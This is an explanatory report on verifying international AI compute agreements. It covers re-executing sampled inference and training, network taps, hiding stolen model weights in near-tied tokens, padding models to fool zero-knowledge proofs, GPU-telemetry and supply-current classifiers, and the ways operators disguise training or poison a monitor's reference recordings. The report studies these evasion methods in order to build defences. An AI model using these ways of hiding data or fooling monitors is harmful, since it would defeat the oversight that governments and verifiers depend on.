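The effect of the licensing bill that Foster plans for 2027 would depend heavily on whether the licences expired. A chip with a permanent licence would keep working if smugglers diverted it after a legal sale, which is how much of the smuggling works. Requiring regular renewal could stop such a chip, but it would also let the US government shut down legally purchased chips in Malaysia or Germany by declining to renew their licences. The flexHEG designers proposed shared signing keys to avoid giving one country that power, and a purely American licence would lack that protection.

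## Checking declared work by running part of it again

Guard processors and licences need new hardware or firmware on every chip. With re-execution, a verifier could leave the chips as they are, record what enters and leaves the data centre, and later repeat a small part of the work on machines it trusts. If an operator says its chips answered a million questions with a particular model, the verifier picks a few hundred at random, runs the same model on them and compares the answers.

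### From the cable to the comparison

Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device, which sends the verifier hashes of a data centre's traffic, as the first stage of such a check. With the later stages added, the process would go roughly like this:

1. All traffic between the chips and the outside world passes through the device. It sits just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, so it can read the content.
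2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could fill freely, such as padding and connection numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the operator could hide messages in those fields or in the gaps between packets.
3. The device hashes the content and sends the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the content itself.
4. The operator declares the work behind the traffic, including the model, the software and the settings.
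5. The verifier picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator must send the matching content to a separate cluster that both sides trust. If it sends anything else, the hash will be wrong.
6. The trusted cluster repeats the work and reports whether the results match, without showing the verifier the model or the data.

The operator has to store its traffic for as long as the agreement requires, but Cankaya and colleagues expect the storage to cost very little compared with the data centre. It is less clear whether the design can keep up with the traffic, because their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packets at the higher speed, but nobody has yet tested the complete design.

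### How many checks are enough

If a share $p$ of the operator's records is false, $n$ random checks find at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The arithmetic is the same as for taking sample chips apart. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is nearly the same whether there are a million records or a billion.

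| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 0.8% of a year's hours on 100,000 H100s. If the operator hid it behind false records that made up the same share of all records, the verifier would need about 375 checks. A run of 10^24 FLOP would require about 3,750 checks.

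The formula assumes that the operator has committed to its declaration before it learns which records the verifier will pick. It also gives every record the same weight, although one might cover a single question and another a month of training. The verifier should pick records with probability proportional to the chip-hours declared for them, or an operator could put all its cheating into one very large record.

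The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false records they examine, the verifier needs twice as many checks. False alarms matter too, because at a rate of 1% per check, an honest operator would fail about three checks in 300.

### Why honest runs differ

A computer rounds the result of each calculation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

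A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result because of rounding. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers put the same question to a language model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had set the model always to choose the most likely next word.

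Most models also choose their words partly at random. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible token a score. In a common method, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who has the seed can recreate them exactly. Any remaining difference comes from rounding, which changes the choice only when the two highest totals are almost equal.

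The verifier feeds the operator's finished answer into the model and checks, for each token, which one the model would have chosen after the same preceding text. If the verifier generated its own answer instead, a single different token could change the rest of it. Karvonen and colleagues say checking is also often three to five times as fast as generating, because a GPU can check all the tokens at once.

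For each token, their method measures how far the operator's choice scores below the verifier's top choice. If the verifier's top choice scores 7.31 and the operator's token scores 7.30, the gap of 0.01 could come from rounding, but a gap of 3 almost certainly doesn't. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a tolerance set by honest runs on trusted hardware.

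### Results for inference

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They collected about a million tokens from each model in each of nine set-ups, some honest and some not. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect an operator who had secretly compressed the model's weights from 16 bits to 4. A treaty verifier would want to catch this because a compressed model needs about a quarter of the memory, which could free chips for other work.

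Compressing only the model's working memory was harder to detect, and detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The tolerance also had to be wider when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. As a result, the basic version of the test missed the two smallest changes for the 30-billion-weight model. The method detected them once the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator.

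Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, which detected the 4-bit model after only two tokens. Such samples show that the declared model processed the text but don't prove that it wrote it, because an operator could write any text it liked, run it through the declared model afterwards and submit the resulting samples.

The tolerance also lets an operator hide data in a model's answers. When two tokens are almost tied, the operator can choose the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. Someone outside who knows the code can then collect the results of hidden work from ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied this as a way to steal a model. For a 30-billion-weight model, their checks reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the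 text could otherwise carry. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction.

The 200-day figure depends on how much text the operator sends out. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same result, about 0.1 bits per token, to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The hidden channel could then carry 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, with every GPU fully busy and the operator controlling every answer, but it is by far the largest leak they found in their design.

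A patient operator could also hide so little in each answer that no single answer looked suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combined evidence from many answers. In their tests of four models, honest replays disagreed on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one disagreement, so a verifier would learn very little from simply counting those answers.

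In this method, the verifier first measures how often honest answers contain disagreements of various sizes. It then in effect bets that suspicious disagreements will be more frequent than expected, keeping a score that starts at one, rises when they are and falls when they are not. An alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. If the honest measurements still apply, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the verifier keeps watching. A change in the software or in the kind of questions users ask could break that guarantee.

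Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each attack. They caught every attacker who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and had no false alarms. But under a treaty the operator would have the seed, and could restrict its hidden data to near-ties. The results were then mixed:

| Model | Hidden data per token | Sequences caught within 250 answers |
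|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 bits | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 bits | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 bits | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 bits | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny rounding difference may send a token through different parts, which could explain why their honest replays disagreed more, but with four models that is only a guess. At 0.030 bits per token, the cluster in Cankaya and colleagues' example could still leak a terabyte in about eight days. A cluster that size would produce far more than 250 answers, so a longer test might catch the leak, but the verifier would have to replay many more answers.

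Removing the differences altogether would be better. On fixed hardware, suitable software can make a model give identical results regardless of what else the server is doing. Cankaya and colleagues say DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The verifier could then demand an exact match, which would leave no tolerance to exploit. The operator would have to record its software versions and how it divided the work among its chips, and the verifier would need the same type of chip or software that reproduces one exactly.

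### Repeating part of a training run

Small differences matter more in training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding error on the first day can affect everything that follows. The verifier therefore has to start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy.

Jia and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The operator saves the model's weights throughout the run and records the data used between saves. Shavit's 2023 scheme relied on a similar record, called a training transcript. Other researchers defeated early versions by forging records that passed the check without doing the claimed training, partly by exploiting the check's tolerance for differences that arise when honest training is repeated.

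Later work has tried to remove that tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate more precisely than necessary and round the intermediate results. If two GPUs get 2.13 and 2.14, both round to 2.1. But if they get 2.149 and 2.151, one rounds down to 2.1 and the other up to 2.2. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

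This method produced exactly the same trained model on three types of Nvidia GPU. But two of the GPUs were gaming cards, and the larger of the two models had only 117 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be about 8,500 times as big, so the result doesn't show that the method is affordable for a frontier training run.

Checking only part of the model also reduces the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE, which divides a model's layers into blocks. During training, the operator records the data passing between blocks and gives the client hashes of the records. The client later chooses some layers and training steps to check. Protected hardware checks that the records match the hashes, then repeats the chosen calculations.

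If a model has 100 layers, the client might check ten of them for a single step, so the protected hardware never has to hold the whole model. But the operator must keep many more records. AFTUNE was meant for customers who pay a company to adapt a model for them, whereas a treaty verifier would face an operator with better laboratories and more to gain from breaking the protected hardware.

### A cluster both sides trust

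Running the work again means giving the trusted cluster everything the operator wants to keep secret. The operator has to be sure the cluster won't leak the model, and the verifier has to be sure the operator hasn't rigged the comparison. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

The cluster used to repeat the work can be small. In about 17 hours, 100 chips could repeat ten minutes of a training run that used 10,000 similar chips, provided they had enough memory for the model. Both sides could guard 100 chips day and night, which would be hard with 10,000. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters among the open problems for verification.

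Exact comparisons work best on the same type of chip that the operator used, but one side may have designed that chip and could have hidden a backdoor in it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the untrusted chips anyway and controlling what leaves the cluster. If the only output is "match" or "no match", a backdoor can leak very little of a model. It could still falsify the result, so the verifier would want to check some of the calculations independently.

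### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to check declared work without a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation gave a particular result, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. For a language model, the operator publishes the model's structure and a fingerprint of its weights. The operator then proves that running weights with that fingerprint on a given question produces a given answer, while keeping the weights secret.

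Proofs take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system took 803 seconds to prove a single token from a 13-billion-weight model, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Another system took 2,646 seconds per token for a model about half that size. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster. The operator could also prove only a random sample of tokens. At 803 seconds each, 300 tokens would take 67 hours, which might be acceptable for an occasional audit, though frontier models are much larger.

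A valid proof can also mislead people about how much computing the operator did. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how to pad a small model to give it the structure of a large one. Some of the added layers pass their input on unchanged. Others are very wide, but only a small part of each carries any information. The padded model gives the same answers as the small one, so the operator can serve users with the small model and still prove that the answers came from the declared one.

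Suppose an operator declares a model with 100 layers of equal size, 80 of which have no effect on the output. It could skip those 80 when answering users, which would take a fifth of the declared computing, and use the rest for something else. It would have to run all 100 layers only when making a proof. The proof would still be correct, because it concerns the answer rather than the amount of computing used to produce it.

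The attack works only if the weights are secret. Repeating the work wouldn't automatically expose it, because a model padded with layers that do nothing would give the right answers on the trusted cluster too. But the cluster would hold the actual weights, so a program there could look for those layers. Baker and colleagues list as another open problem how to test for code and data that operators design to fool re-execution. Until such tests exist, a verifier should be cautious about using a declared model's size to account for chip-hours.

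### Work that nobody declared

Re-execution can show that declared work ran, but not that nothing else ran alongside it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) gives a simple example in which training runs as a second process on a GPU doing declared inference, using the capacity the inference leaves spare. Every declared answer is genuine, so the operator would pass all 300 checks.

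A verifier therefore needs other evidence about the remaining capacity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume that the declared work ran and ask how much additional computation a power meter could miss. Repeating the declared work also helps answer that question, because it shows how much energy the work should have used.

The network device makes hidden training less useful, because the operator still has to get the trained model out of the building. But some valuable results are very small, such as which design worked best in a set of secret experiments. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. By faking failures and choosing where each one cuts off an answer, the operator could send out about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day. That is far too little to steal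 a model but enough to report the results of many experiments.

The device also does not limit secret messages going in, since users can type anything. Cankaya and colleagues are working on similar recorders for the cables between chips inside the cluster. Those could capture the data that chips exchange during a hidden training run, as well as its final result.

Another approach is to fill the chip's spare memory so that a second job won't fit. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The verifier loads 60 gigabytes of random data, which the operator can't compress. It then sends a new random number at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, and the chip must calculate an answer from that number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the chip has to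 fetch it over a slower connection.

In 550 measurements, moving the data delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. Running a language model with 72 billion weights on the same chip pushed part of the test data out of fast memory and made the delay visible. The test used little power and barely slowed the chip's other work, because it ran only occasionally.

The difference remained clear when Monfared and colleagues ran the test remotely. But an operator could pass the challenge to an identical idle GPU. The researchers also did not set an alarm threshold or measure how often the test would miss a violation or flag an honest operator.

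Honest operators need some free memory too. A server that answers questions uses it to keep track of users' conversations, and the amount it needs changes constantly. But even a small allowance per chip adds up across a cluster. Five gigabytes on each of 10,000 chips is 50 terabytes. If training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, as is typical of common methods, that would be enough to train a model with about three trillion weights, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

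Such a run would still need spare processing time. Monfared and colleagues therefore also tested puzzles that occupy the chip's calculating units and take longer to solve when another job is running. On an H100, larger language models slowed the matrix-multiplication puzzles more. But these puzzles have to run continuously, which uses a lot of power and slows honest work. The declared inference also delays the answers, so the verifier would have to know how much delay it should cause before attributing any extra delay to a hidden job.

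## Reading the chip's own activity counters

Memory tests and timed puzzles are indirect ways to check whether a chip is doing undeclared work. Every Nvidia GPU already measures its own activity, and ordinary software can read the results. Engineers use these readings, known as telemetry, to spot idle, faulty or overheating chips. The readings include power draw, temperature, clock speed, the amount of memory in use, how busy the processor is, and how fast data moves between the GPU and the host computer.

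Nvidia's management library, NVML, supplies readings of the chip's activity with almost no loss of speed. These readings reveal little that an operator needs to keep secret. Other Nvidia tools report more, such as how heavily the matrix-multiplying circuits and the fast links between GPUs are used. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking such counters against the chip's power draw.

### Why training looks different

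Training and inference both run a forward pass, but a training step also has a backward pass and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update reads and rewrites a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic, so the processor spends much of the time waiting. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp found that this causes a brief, deep dip in power, and that the update is the most distinctive feature of training.

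Training repeats the same step thousands of times, so the readings from a chip's activity counters change at regular intervals. Training on several GPUs also produces regular bursts of traffic as the chips combine their updates. During inference, the timing of the changes depends on when users send questions and how long the answers are.

The extra arithmetic in training is harder to use as evidence, because the counters don't record how much text a chip has processed. A chip that trains on a million tokens does about as much arithmetic as one that runs inference on three million. The extra arithmetic is therefore most useful to a verifier who has another record of the declared work.

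Another simple test would be the ratio of arithmetic to data moved from memory, which is high in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. A language model reading a long question can have almost the same ratio as one in training, because it processes all the tokens at once. When it writes an answer one token at a time, the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each token, so the ratio is much lower. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a classifier would have to track how the readings change over time.

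### A classifier for hidden training

Researchers published a classifier in June 2026. To build it, they ran 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of 1,404 runs. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering. During each run, a program recorded nine signals about once a second.

The classifier divides each recording into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 numbers for each window. Some are averages and spreads, while others measure how regularly the power rises and falls or how quickly memory fills at the start. A random forest then combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these numbers.

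In the version meant for actual use, one forest classifies work as AI or non-AI, and another classifies AI work as training or not. The second forest uses only patterns, not absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Otherwise it might learn that a certain wattage means training, which would be wrong on a different chip.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. No run had windows in both the training data and the test data. When Rahman and Tajdari tested an earlier version on ordinary workloads that were not in its training data, its accuracy averaged 97.6%. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

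Accuracy also hardly fell on unfamiliar chips. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, the classifier scored 100% in eight cases out of nine. The exception was the B200, for which Rahman and Tajdari give 99.8% in their results table and 99.4% in the text. This test probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the training data presumably included many of the same programs running on other chips. On the laptop chip, for example, accuracy was only 95.1% when the classifier was trained on some of that chip's programs and tested on others. Training on a single GPU model and testing on another also worked less well, especially from a gaming card to a data-centre chip. All the chips tested were made by Nvidia, so the results do not cover Huawei's chips or Google's TPUs.

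A classifier can also learn what language-model training looks like and reject everything else. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* investigates this using power readings from one GPU, recorded while it trained and ran Llama and Qwen models and trained two older kinds of neural network. The approach suits a verifier who wants to confirm that a declared training run took place, since it doesn't need examples of every other program. It seems less suited to finding hidden training, because an operator could avoid detection by making the training look unusual.

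### Results against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 kinds of disguise for AI training workloads, tested them, and retrained the classifier on the results. Once retrained on a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. In a harder test, they left one kind out of the classifier's training data and checked whether it could still detect that kind.

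| Type of disguise | Kinds tested | Detection before learning from any disguise | Detection after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one GPU | 14 | 0–100% | 59–100%, mean 94% |
| Training on several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 87% and 43% |

The average detection rate for an unseen kind was 92% across all 20 kinds, or 95% without the two whose designers knew how the classifier worked. *Workload Identification* gives 98.2% for this test, but that is the classifier's overall accuracy. The high rates for several GPUs are encouraging because frontier models are trained on many chips.

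But these averages are for a classifier that had already learned from other disguises in the same round, invented by the same two researchers. The existing classifier often did much worse at the start of a new round. Its lowest detection rate for training under any one disguise was 20% in the second round, 48% in the third, 71% in the fourth, and 6% in the fifth, when the opponent knew how the classifier worked.

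A real operator could test disguises in private and use only the best one. The verifier would have to discover that disguise before training the classifier to recognise it. I therefore think the detection rates at the start of each round better indicate how often a verifier would catch a surprise attack than the 92–95%, which it might achieve after a lot of practice.

Longer observation might help detect even the hardest disguise. An hour contains 120 separate 30-second windows. If the classifier flagged 43% of windows in every disguised run, it would raise about 52 flags an hour, compared with about four for honest work. But if it flagged nearly every window in some runs and almost none in others, longer observation would not reveal the runs it missed.

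Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguises slow training so much that they would be uneconomic for a frontier model. That is plausible, but their experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server and trained models with at most 70 billion weights. They also wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI programming. An operator that wrote its own low-level GPU code would have more control over what the chip does from moment to moment.

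### More detailed counters

GPUs can also count individual operations and the bytes that move through each level of memory. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check claims about a model's size during inference. If an operator claims that its model has at least a certain size, *Wave* searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same readings, and accepts the claim if it finds none. It can check a claimed maximum size in a similar way.

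The test files published with *Wave* cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen designs on an H100 and two gaming cards, and include claimed model sizes 25% above or below the true size. A check like this could expose an operator who declares a large model but serves a small one, even one padded in a way that can fool zero-knowledge proofs.

*Wave*'s measurements slow jobs down too much for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. Occasional checks would be feasible, but the operator would notice the slowdown and could switch to the declared model until the check was over.

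*TokenJoule* (2026) predicts a chip's activity from the model and the hardware in order to estimate energy use. In 151 training and inference runs, its predictions differed from the counter readings by an average of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. A verifier with access to detailed counters could similarly predict the readings for declared work and check whether the actual readings were higher. But on 100,000 H100s, errors of this size could conceal a training run at the EU threshold unless they cancelled out over many runs.

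### Who controls the readings

All these methods assume that the readings are genuine, but the readings pass through software that the machine's owner controls. An operator could invent numbers, or could record the readings from a day of permitted inference and replay them while the chip trains a forbidden model. *Workload Identification* points out that no improvement to the classifier would detect the replay, because the replayed readings came from real inference.

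Rahman and Tajdari list three kinds of hardware support that would make the readings trustworthy:

- The monitoring program must read the counters by a route the operator cannot alter, such as protected firmware on the GPU.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware and include a fresh number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot substitute or replay them.
- Secure boot must protect the monitoring program and classifier, or the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

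Nvidia's existing signed reports do not include a continuous record of activity, and the sensors that take the readings would also need protection against tampering.

An independent measurement can check the counters. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with one GPU to a smart plug and collected 13,571 pairs of readings. For ordinary work, each extra watt that the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some disguised runs drew 180–230 watts outside the GPU, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, so the plug detected activity that the GPU's counters missed. A current probe owned by the verifier avoids the operator's software altogether.

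In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that an agreement between rival states use evidence from network taps instead, with optional checks on the chips' memory.

### Signals from an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues try to avoid the need for trustworthy counters. Their memory test and matrix puzzles are two of four timed challenges, and the other two use different parts of the chip.

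In one challenge, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. The time this takes is random, with a standard deviation as large as its average. The average of $n$ times therefore has a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The verifier would need about 400 answers to detect a 10% slowdown with a margin of two standard errors.

Another challenge makes the GPU repeatedly square a very large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding more processors doesn't speed up the chain. The times vary much less, so the verifier needs fewer answers. But this challenge uses the GPU's general-purpose circuits, while large language models do over 90% of their arithmetic in matrix multiplication, which runs mostly on specialised circuits.

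In the matrix puzzle, the GPU uses those specialised circuits to multiply two matrices, each with 32,768 rows and columns, which takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication, by multiplying the matrices and the answer by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. The five checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the puzzle.

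Monfared and colleagues ran the matrix and memory tests on Nvidia's H100, but they ran the hash and squaring puzzles on the T4, a much smaller and older chip. All the competing jobs were inference, so the experiments show that the puzzles can detect a busy chip but don't show whether they can distinguish training from inference.

### Where the counters are useful today

Counters are already good enough for a cloud company that wants to watch its customers. Rahman and Tajdari tested this situation, in which the customer can disguise its training but can't forge the readings. Cloud companies also have commercial reasons to collect this information. *Detecting Anomalies in Machine Learning Infrastructure via Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware readings to look for problems in machines when the cloud company can't see what its users are doing.

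A company that adopted the classifier would first have to test it on its own customers' work. Rahman and Tajdari did not include inference servers that handle many users at once, which are among the most common honest uses of AI chips. If such servers often looked like training, the false-alarm rate could be much higher than 3.06%. Nvidia's full confidential computing mode is another obstacle because it turns off the performance counters.

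A correct flag also shows only that a chip is training something, not whether the model is permitted or what data the customer is using. The cloud company can add up the chip-hours flagged as training to estimate whether a customer could have passed a FLOP threshold, unless the customer has split the run among several companies.

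## Measuring a chip's current from outside

Unlike the activity counters, a sensor on a GPU's supply cable does not depend on the operator's software. It records how the chip's current rises and falls with its workload. If the verifier owns the sensor and protects it from tampering, the operator can produce a misleading reading only by changing what the chip does.

### The probe

A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wire that closes around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field induces a small voltage in the coil, which a digitiser converts into readings. The coil works through the cable's insulation, so the cable doesn't have to be cut. In the experiments so far, the digitiser took between 200,000 and 10 million readings a second, whereas Nvidia's counters update only tens of times a second.

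The coil responds only to changes in current. The one used in these experiments does not detect changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure a steady current or the total energy a chip uses. It also misses the current that reaches the card through its slot instead of the cable.

Fitting coils to a whole data centre would be a lot of work. The experiments used an H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own supply cable, but Baker and colleagues warn that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigned servers, with an extra part between each chip and its power supply. One sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

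### Telling training from other work

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work on one H200 for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each run ten times on inference and ten times on each of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle.

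Their program reduces each trace to 30 numbers. Most describe how the signal divides between fast and slow fluctuations, and the rest describe its timing, such as how regularly the current rises and falls. None depends on the signal's absolute strength. Two random forests then sort the traces in the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

The program was right 97% of the time when Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on language models it had not learned from. Calling every trace "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still 95% with 38,000 readings a second instead of 10 million.

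Two features of the recordings limit how widely the 97% figure applies. The inference traces only show models reading text, not generating it. Reading is probably harder to tell apart from training, because it uses the chip in a similar way, but a real service spends much of its time generating. Every training trace also contained at least one complete, easily recognised update of the weights. Scher and Thiergart put one training step of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording of a similar run could miss the update altogether.

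### Results against disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces in which they tried to make training look like inference, testing four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. The ranges below are 95% intervals for the share of disguised training that the program detected.

| Disguise | Program had learned from no disguises | Program had learned from the other three |
|---|---|---|
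| Breaking up the weight updates | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing inference with training that changes few weights | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The hardest disguise worked because the update took up only about 1% of each recording and barely affected the averages. The added rule detects the dip in current that the update causes. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule just strictly enough that no ordinary inference or non-AI recording triggered it, so it could not add false alarms on those recordings. When they set it using only part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, it did add some false alarms.

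They also wrote the rule after seeing which disguise beat the program. The 98% shows that a verifier can repair a known weakness, while the 48–88% is a better guide to how the program might do against a new disguise. That range is somewhat better than the 43% Rahman and Tajdari achieved with counters against a similar disguise, and the program used a much shorter recording.

Disguises also slow training down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, training lost between 28% and 69% of its speed. At those rates, a run at the EU threshold would need 10 to 23 million chip-hours instead of 7 million, making it harder to hide from a verifier who counts chip-hours.

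### Flagging everything that is not declared

A classifier has to learn what training looks like, and an operator can keep inventing training that looks different. Scher and Thiergart outlined an alternative, in which the verifier learns what the permitted work looks like and treats anything else as suspicious. Kimpson tested it in November 2026 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, under the name "signature check". It works like this:

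1. The verifier records the chip's current while the operator runs each kind of work on its declaration.
2. A program called an isolation forest learns from these recordings. It splits the examples at random again and again, and gives a high score to anything that ends up alone after only a few splits.
3. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold, which is the score that only 5% of their five-second windows exceed.
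4. The monitor then scores a new five-second window every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was generating text, reading text and sitting idle. On one day, Kimpson hid episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

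In other tests, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each of five kinds of disguise, although it had not learned from any of them. One disguise was to run training as a second process beside the declared inference, which re-execution cannot expose. However, the margin was thin, with permitted work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation. This approach is reasonable if the operator has agreed to declare everything, but it would suit a cloud company badly because its customers can run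 whatever they like.

Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers to the new recordings. The classifier trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs that hid training beside inference, but it labelled every window of text-reading as training. The other, trained only on ordinary workloads, made that mistake 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the three runs. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, because Kimpson's version of the method also scored only 91% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own traces. Still, the results suggest that 97% accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another, even on the same type of GPU.

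### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of permitted work used to train the program and set the threshold. Kimpson damaged the reference to see how this would affect the check.

| What the program learned from | What set the threshold | Hidden episodes missed | Response to permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating, reading and idling | Generating and idling | None of 188 | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
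| Generating only | Generating only | Alarm already on for 164 of 188 | In alarm 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating only | Generating and idling | All 188 | No alarms |

An incomplete reference usually makes the monitor fail in a way the verifier can notice. If the verifier forgets to record the idle chip, for example, the monitor flags idling as suspicious and raises the alarm almost constantly, which makes it useless.

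The case in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor raised no alarms, just as it would with an honest operator. The program had not learned about idling and gave it very high scores. But the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling, so the threshold rose above those scores. Training scored lower than idling, so it went undetected.

An operator could cause a similar silent failure by secretly training while the verifier records the reference. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about half an hour) that set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the hardest of the runs that hid training beside inference. When training made up 7% of the data the program learned from, the monitor stopped flagging ordinary training that changes all of a model's weights.

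A test of the monitor has to use training that resembles the permitted work as closely as a disguised run would. Checking that the alarm goes off during ordinary training is not enough. That check would reveal the problem with the monitor in the last row, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but it would miss the 90 seconds of contamination, because that monitor still flagged more than 99%.

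Recording over several days also helps. In a rough check, Kimpson built references from a few minutes of recording on a single day, and the monitor flagged 29% of the same text-generating work on other days. The verifier should also keep some recordings of permitted work out of the references, to test whether the monitor accepts them.

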